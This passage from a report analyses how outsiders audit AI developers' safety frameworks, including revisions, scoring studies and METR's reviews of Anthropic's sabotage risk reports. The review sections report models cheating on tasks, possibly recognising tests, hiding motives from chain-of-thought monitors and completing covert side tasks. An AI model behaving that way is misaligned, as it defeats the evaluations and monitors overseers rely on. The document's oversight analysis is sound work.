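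The sample deliberately includes at least two statements of each kind, so its proportions don't represent the documents as a whole. Even a full count would depend on how the auditor divided the text. For example, a single numbered paragraph on reports of noncompliance in Anthropic's policy contains about ten separate promises. An auditor could check five of them against company records, such as whether staff can report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer responsible for the policy. Four require interpreting words or ideas, including "promptly" and protection from retaliation. The last is the optional public notice.

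The answers about agreement are predictions. To test them, two auditors could answer the same items separately from the same records. The raw percentage of matching answers would be misleading if most answers were "yes". If each auditor answered "yes" to 90% of the items at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

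With 88% observed agreement, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### Why a number is not enough

Two of the Anthropic statements contain exact numbers, but an auditor could easily check only one of them. Anthropic creates a record when it gives an employee access to a report, so anyone with those records can count the employees and compare the total with 200. Nobody has yet replaced every researcher with a model, so there is no record of what that would cost. The auditor would have to estimate how many attempts the models would need, how much human supervision would remain, and the total cost. A factor of 5 is a generous margin, but two competent people could easily disagree about whether the cost falls within it.

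Anthropic's 30-day deadline has a different weakness, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater. Staff could argue about a model for three months before reaching a determination, publish 20 days later and still pass. Splitting the check into two questions would help. An auditor can answer yes or no to whether Anthropic met the deadline, but judging whether it should have reached the determination sooner requires reading the internal discussion.

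Anthropic's promise about reviewers' commentary is easy to check but weaker than it first appears. Anthropic promises only to ask for commentary within 30 days, so it keeps the promise even if a reviewer takes 90. This is reasonable, because an independent reviewer should not have to work to the company's timetable. But a careless auditor could easily write the checklist item as whether the commentary arrived within 30 days, and report a violation of something Anthropic never promised.

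The comparison with older filters shows how a developer can make a vague word easier to check. "Robust" has no fixed meaning, but an auditor can try the same attacks on both sets of filters and count how many succeed against each. This only works if the company has kept the old filters and nobody has trained the new ones on those attacks. Attackers also improve, so filters could remain as robust as the originals, and so comply with the commitment, but no longer be adequate.

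Critics have complained that OpenAI's framework lacks comparisons like this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the second version clearly better than the first but "underspecified". The post objected that the sections on safeguards generally contain nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Without that standard, an auditor can confirm that OpenAI tested a safeguard but not that the result was good enough under OpenAI's own rules.

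*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary in the Frontier Risk newsletter, describes two main changes in the company's latest revision. The first is a set of "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger a proportionate assessment when risks become significant but before they reach the more serious critical level. This is an if-then trigger, but as the newsletter describes it, an auditor would have to interpret both "significant" and "proportionate". The second is a higher security standard for misuse risks, which builds on level 2 of a scale from the research institute RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers. At least the RAND part should be easier to check, because the auditor can use a standard that the company did not write.

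### What revision does to a checklist

A developer can change its framework after it acts but before an auditor reviews what it did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had issued four newer versions by 8 July. An annual review ending on 30 June 2026 would have to apply five versions, from 2.2 to 3.3. Every checklist item would need a start date, and many would also need an end date. Google DeepMind's framework has changed less often, with four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

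Anthropic's updates page links to a marked-up comparison for most of the smaller revisions but not for version 3.0, which the company describes as a comprehensive rewrite. An auditor therefore has to match the old items to the new ones for the largest revision. The table lists some of the main changes.

| Subject | Before | After | Effect on a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety pledge | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep risk "below acceptable levels" (2.2) | Promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors (3.0) | Broad item gone, narrower ones added |
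| Safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls (earlier versions) | A strong argument that the risk is low (3.0) | Items gone |
| Timing of assessments | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements (2.0) | A Risk Report every three to six months (3.0) | Easier to check |
| Outside experts | Anthropic "may also solicit" their input (2025) | Full external review under two conditions (3.0) | Firmer, but Anthropic judges the conditions |
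| Powers of the trust | No right to request a review | Can request external reviews and approves the reviewers (3.2) | New items |
| Who sees the unredacted Risk Report | All staff with regular clearance (3.3) | At least 200 employees (3.4) | Still easy to check, but promises less |
| Redactions | Disclosed in practice | Anthropic must disclose each one (3.4) | New item |

The pledge in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was hard to check because an auditor would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. But it was important because a reviewer could use it to conclude that Anthropic should not have released a model. Many of the new items in version 3.4 concern reports, reviews and approvals. A checklist based on that version could well have more clear-cut items than one based on version 2.2, and Anthropic could pass more of them, even though it now promises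 less about the outcome.

The change in timing helps auditors because anyone can look up when Anthropic published a report. An outsider could not tell when effective compute had risen fourfold, because that measure adjusts computing power for improvements in efficiency.

Anthropic defends dropping the broad pledge by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It dropped the lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". The Centre for the Governance of AI concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An Anthropic employee pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,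 that the company had always been able to revise its policy, even if readers thought it had bound itself.

A company can also revise an item after failing it. After missing its three-month evaluation deadline in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible. But the same delay would pass under the new rule, and an auditor who saw only the new checklist would not know that the company had missed a deadline. Auditors should keep a list of retired items, with the last answer to each and the company's reason for removing it. The published changelog is a good start, and shows, for instance, that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That promise would have made a fairly clear yes/no item.

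Some revisions keep an item but change how an auditor should answer it. In version 3.0, Anthropic's automated-research threshold referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean researchers' productivity, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI makes progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but a simultaneous slowdown in the growth of computing power keeps the overall pace constant. Under the earlier wording, an auditor could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

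### Whether checkable promises have to be trivial

Homewood and colleagues want developers to replace optional clauses with if-then commitments. In a 2025 clause, for example, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. They propose that Anthropic specify what would trigger a consultation. Anthropic's later rule on external review has this if-then form, though it covers Risk Reports rather than those decisions. They also cite a Google DeepMind statement that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". Google DeepMind could instead name its sources of new information, explain how it will choose among measures, and make someone responsible for them. Reviewers could list the commitments they found too vague to check, so that the company can clarify them in the next version.

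Meetings, documents and dates are the easiest things to promise in a form that can be checked, so a developer that expects an audit might make plenty of these promises and avoid anything difficult. One of Anthropic's first roadmap goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, and it reported that it had achieved this by 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect. Launching a project is easy to verify but shows little about whether the research will work. To its credit, Anthropic then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

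A more serious problem is that a precise promise can be the wrong one. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin because its methods could not establish one. It also dropped a rule to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, since specific methods can go out of date. And it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. These are good reasons to allow changes, but allowing them also gives a developer more room to choose a favourable test after seeing the results.

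Failing an easy item is much stronger evidence about a developer than passing it. Suppose 99% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would pass. A pass multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, while a fail multiplies the odds that it is careless by 0.10 / 0.01, or 10. If 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would pass a more demanding item, one pass multiplies the odds of carefulness by 4. Ten passes on easy items would multiply them by only about 2.6, and by less if passing one makes passing the others more likely.

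Easy items are worth keeping to catch the rare failure, but a high count of passes is weak evidence that a company takes the risk seriously. The same applies to published scores that add up many small items. Before including an item, its author could consider whether a company that didn't care about the risk would pass it anyway.

Precise promises can also be demanding. OpenAI's practice of training its frontier models with no live internet access is fairly easy to check and probably inconvenient to maintain. For evaluations, a developer could promise to write down each test and its pass mark before running it, and to record any later change and the reason for it. An auditor could compare the dates, and someone with technical expertise could judge whether the test was good enough. That would preserve most of the flexibility Anthropic wanted while making it harder to change the pass mark unnoticed.

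A developer might still respond by promising less, and no checklist based on its framework would show this. The auditor would have to compare the framework with earlier versions and with other developers' frameworks, and report what is missing.

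## Item-by-item checks of AI developers made so far

Several groups of researchers have scored AI developers on lists of criteria, mostly using what the companies publish about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks as limited so far. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standardized external audits.

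### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, and developing ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

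The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. Many of the phrases don't make clear what a company must do to meet them, so the researchers also wrote criteria for each indicator. For "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

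The reviewers accepted only evidence that the company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The whole group then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

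Companies scored lowest on security for model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The averages differ because the abstract counts Palantir as a zero, while the detailed scores give it full marks by default because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that does not guard them at all, and companies have good security reasons not to publish such details. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

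The reasons behind individual zeros vary a great deal.

| Company | Indicator | Why it got a zero |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Programme to detect insider threats | The researchers found no evidence of one |
| Anthropic | Access to weights only for staff who need it | Its policy described access controls, but not specifically for weights |
| Adobe | Internal red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses) | Adobe tested its image generator, but it was unclear which risks the tests covered |
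| Salesforce | AI systems included in its bug bounty | It had a bounty but did not specify that AI systems were covered |
| Microsoft | Helping citizens understand AI | It hosted a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, which the researchers considered a one-off |

OpenAI's score of zero does not show whether it had an insider-threat programme. It counts the same in the total as Microsoft's score, although the researchers knew what Microsoft had done and judged it insufficient.

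Anthropic's zero is debatable. In October 2024, before the cut-off, Anthropic described controls that would give staff only temporary access to model weights, with the fewest permissions necessary. It presented these as non-binding plans but added that many of its planned security measures were already in place.

The researchers were also sometimes generous, giving companies credit for helpful steps even when other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

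Companies that do not make audio or images received full points for marking such content, which accounted for four of Nvidia's 15 points. An OCC examiner would have answered "NA" for these items. If the researchers had left out these 32 automatic points and Palantir's three, companies would have earned about 50% of the available points instead of 53%.

### How often the two scorers agreed

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. If each awarded a point 53% of the time, they would agree about half the time by chance (0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50), which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.51. This is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, a disappointing result for yes/no items. Wang and colleagues mainly blamed the vague wording of the commitments and differences in how much detail companies published. They refined their criteria as they went along, so two people starting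 with the final version might agree more often.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members may have scored higher because they do more to keep their promises, or because they are large or well-funded companies that publish a lot about their models. A study based on published evidence cannot separate the two explanations.

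Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show they were met, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matched its actions to its commitments. The current version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, groups its practices by theme and lists the related commitments under each. This is helpful, but Anthropic introduces its list of risk-assessment techniques with "we may employ", so readers cannot tell which ones it used for a particular model.

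### Grading twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded only companies' documents, whereas the White House study tried to find out what companies did. A company could therefore get a high score without keeping any of its promises, or a low one despite good practices it had not written down.

Researchers at SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria are deliberately demanding because they draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework clearly states the most risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or amount of economic damage. Scores range from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, with five steps in between. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

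Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the highest score any company got on each criterion, using the same weights.

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
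| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The four areas count equally, so the overall ceiling is their average, (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) / 4, or about 54%. A company that copied the best passage on every point would reach this ceiling, which is triple the median score.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the highest ceiling because companies can adopt practices that banks and other industries have used for decades, such as risk committees and internal audits. Good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify, and nine scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks.

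The 54% is good evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks, but weaker evidence that they could all carry them out. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. G42, for example, got 90% for its risk committee, while no other company got more than 25%. A company whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold can easily promise a lot. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. The researchers disclose this, but a grader who did not know the framework's writers would have been better.

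Like METR's counts of elements, the scores measure what a framework contains, not its quality. A developer could earn marks for promising an audit by people who lack the expertise to do it. The researchers call their rubric detailed but admit that it is not always easy to tell "partially addressed" (25%) from "moderately addressed" (50%). One person scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed everything. This helps with consistency but does not show how often people scoring separately would disagree.

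The 34% applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR also used, and not to the current version. It also does not cover Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the researchers excluded because they considered it less comprehensive. Anthropic uses that framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

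Fixed outside criteria can also show when a developer starts promising less. Google DeepMind lost marks when it moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0. The old version named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". A promise that safety cases "will be updated" became a statement that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind's internal practices may not have changed, but its published commitments now give outsiders less to check.

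### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts decided the grades from public data and information supplied by the companies. The grades are therefore the experts' judgements of evidence organized by indicator.

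Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with 2.66 (C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for safety frameworks was a B-, and two companies got an F. On existential safety, which covers threats to all of humanity, six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+.

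Some of the low grades may reflect companies' failure to answer the institute's survey. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), Cumming welcomed the fact that five leading companies had answered it for the first time. In the July edition, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, and three of those four failed overall. Mistral objected that the criteria do not suit its practice of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The objection may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral did not answer the survey.

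An overall grade cannot show whether a company kept a particular promise. eWeek also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The reviewers' more specific findings are probably more useful. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Three of these companies still got the three highest grades.

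### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

It is often more informative to test one promise against one event. Anthropic did this with the four lapses it reported in October 2024.

Anthropic's three-day delay in its evaluations was easy to check for anyone with the dates, but the company held them, and the public learned of the delay because the company announced it. The delay shows almost nothing about risk. Anthropic says its teams used the extra time to improve how they drew out the model's abilities, so the late results may have been more reliable than on-time results would have been.

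The missing testing techniques were potentially more serious. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. If testers keep the best of ten independent attempts, it will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). A test with one attempt would badly underestimate what the model could do for someone willing to retry and able to recognize a good answer. Anthropic recorded the gap in an internal report and judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. Its announcement did not include the evidence an outsider would need to check that judgment.

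Self-reporting covers only the lapses that a company finds and decides to disclose. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that gives employees more ways to report violations and lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help Anthropic find more lapses, but it still decides what to tell the public about most of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that reaching that conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Under its policy at the time, a model that crossed the threshold would need a written case explaining the main risks from misalignment and how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier, so a reader could check that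 the report existed without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

This approach is sensible because a company has a strong incentive to decide that a model falls below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

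### GPT-5.3-Codex and one ambiguous condition

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. One of her main examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first to be classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. She argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". By Gallagher's account, the company acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

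OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the misalignment safeguards were meant to apply only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human help. It also said it did not have a robust way to test for this autonomy. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

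If the critics are right, the item has one condition, the model met it, and OpenAI broke its commitment. If OpenAI is right, there are two conditions, and the correct answer would be "unknown" rather than "not applicable", because OpenAI could not reliably test for the second condition. By releasing the model without the safeguards, OpenAI in effect treated that unknown as a "no". OpenAI could prevent a repeat by stating whether both conditions must hold and what it will do when it cannot test one of them.

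The framework and the safety report were both public, so outsiders could argue about the wording on equal terms with the company. But they could not tell from either document how dangerous the release was, which depended on how likely the model was to act against its developer's intentions and how well existing measures would have contained it.

### xAI's 50% limit

This kind of argument can arise even when a commitment sets an exact number. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that carry out tasks on their own.

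Outsiders could tell whether the model's score passed, but it was unclear whether the rule covered coding models. If xAI wanted to exempt them, it should have written that into the framework beforehand, because an exemption announced only after a model fails the test is much less credible.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher describes this as an honesty rate, but it would be just below the limit only if it is the rate of lying. Even then, the pass would not show much. With 1,000 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 49% could easily have a true rate above 50%. There is also no reason to think that a model becomes safe at 49% and dangerous at 51%.

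### A disputed evaluation and a missing report

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises evaluations in its framework when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

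The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

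Comparing a reasoning mode with a standard model probably exaggerates the improvement, and a comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. Still, it is hard to argue that such a large gain is not "material", whatever caused it. In the quoted passage of the framework, Google promises to run an evaluation but not to publish it. If Google ran the additional tests before the release, it may have kept its promise, but only Google could show that. The reasoning score does not measure dangerous abilities, though it is a good reason to test for them again.

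It is easier to show that a report is missing altogether. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Anyone could check whether there was a card at release. But xAI's framework was still a draft at the time, so the company could argue that the promise was not yet in force.

The missing card does not itself show that Grok 4 was dangerous, but the researchers add, citing AI Lab Watch, that the model's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published the following month.

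## Substantive reviews of AI developers made so far

Outsiders could not tell from Grok 4's missing model card how dangerous the model was. To judge that, a reviewer needs to see the developer's private evidence and know enough to question it. METR has published several reviews of this kind, mostly of Anthropic.

METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, followed in 2026 by *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In each case, METR judged Anthropic's written argument that its models posed little risk of a particular kind. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as poisoning the training data of a successor model, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

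| | Opus 4 and 4.1: sabotage | Opus 4.6: sabotage | Opus 4.6: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| METR published | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Private material | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results from monitoring the pace of research |
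| Did METR agree that the risk was low? | Yes | Yes, but it found several supporting claims weak | Yes, but not on the evidence in Anthropic's report |

METR grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR raised no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

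### A checklist answer that Anthropic corrected

METR used a checklist in its review of Opus 4. It listed ten assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation.

One assumption concerned training pressure on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, and anyone monitoring its reasoning will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report.

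A reviewer who had stopped at the checklist would have relied on an answer that Anthropic later corrected. But the checklist was useful, because it gave METR a specific statement to question.

METR also wanted to compare the answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. This is weak evidence, because even if one in five suitable employees would have contradicted an answer, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of finding no contradiction.

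METR's main disagreement was with a step in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and inferred that a deceptive motive would probably have shown up somewhere. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive may not be a complex task, since a model could learn it as a habit in training and never need to reason about it in writing. If a checklist item covered whether Anthropic had evidence for its claim about complex tasks, a reviewer would mark it "yes" despite this gap in the argument.

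METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, although Anthropic explained its method. The estimates were also among the few redacted details that METR considered important to its assessment, so readers of the public report had to rely on METR's judgment of figures that METR had itself accepted on trust.

The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six significant and seventeen minor issues, but Anthropic fixed many of them before publication, so the published counts are lower than the number of issues the review found.

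### Tests that a model might recognize

By February 2026 Anthropic was claiming that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR described its own view of this claim as "uncertain". It expected the model to detect that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it affected the results, so METR could not tell how strongly the good results supported the claim.

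While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR had also found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not used identical methods to look for cheating in the two models. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

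One exchange between Anthropic and METR would be very hard to turn into a checklist item. Anthropic had reported that its model Opus 4.6 was good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

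Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review. METR then wrote a second review, which dropped two significant and six minor issues, and published both reviews. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version. This is sensible because that review shows what Anthropic considered good enough before anyone outside objected.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to reach a conclusion before a model's release won't have that evidence.

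### Sixteen employees and a 50% option

Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

At first, three respondents answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". A checklist item could have caught this mistake if the reviewer could see the individual responses.

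The other problems were matters of judgement. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so 16 people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it impossible. The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out. Because Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, it could correct answers that overstated the capability but not those that understated it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

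METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. It pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold, it cited the pace of progress rather than full automation.

Anthropic had assumed that automation would come to AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

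METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore overestimate Anthropic's evidence. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

### Reviews under Anthropic's policy

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* described the 2025 exercise as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic's current policy asks external reviewers to cover the same topics as METR did: whether the report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how to reduce the risk further. They must also assess the redactions.

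Anthropic has set fairly strict rules for choosing these reviewers. They need experience with evaluations and the ways evaluations can mislead, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and managers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

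Anthropic appears to have arranged the three reviews voluntarily. It commissioned the first two before these rules existed, and it had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold that makes a review compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 Risk Report and should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway.

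### What a reviewer gets to see

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four kinds, which are equally useful for describing adequacy reviews. The last column of the table is based on their definitions.

| Evidence | Examples | What it can help a reviewer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organization charts | What the company intends and who is responsible |
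| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Whether the company has turned its intentions into procedures |
| Operational | Staff interviews, outside enquiries | Whether people follow the procedures |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Whether the systems work as the company describes |

Homewood and colleagues would use only structural evidence for a minimal review and all four kinds of evidence for a comprehensive one. But the amount of each kind matters as much as the range. METR had at least a little of each when it reviewed Opus 4, though its operational evidence included only one interview and its technical evidence was mostly what Anthropic chose to supply.

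Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Time can be a constraint even when access is good. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but METR took nine weeks to review a single section on automated research.

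Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study of public companies that found 247 security incidents arising through third parties between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording which files reviewers open, vetting reviewers as the company would vet its own staff, and using supervised reading rooms. These precautions would let a company share its secrets with a reviewer while protecting them, but would make the review slower and more expensive.

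### Confirming a developer's work or testing it independently

The depth of a review also depends on whose methods the reviewer uses. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check whether the developer ran its evaluations properly and drew the right conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they test the model or its safeguards with their own methods.

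The Forum describes three ways to confirm a developer's work:

- Replication means running the developer's tests again. It can expose errors in how the developer ran them, but it is expensive, and the results vary somewhat because models do not always give the same answer.
- A methodology review considers whether a test measures the right thing, for instance whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge. It cannot catch mistakes made while running the test.
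- A holistic review follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. It can find faulty reasoning, but it relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, and different reviewers may reach different conclusions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports were mainly holistic, though METR also drew on its own measurements. For a robustness assessment, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. Reading OpenAI's description of the system would probably not have revealed them.

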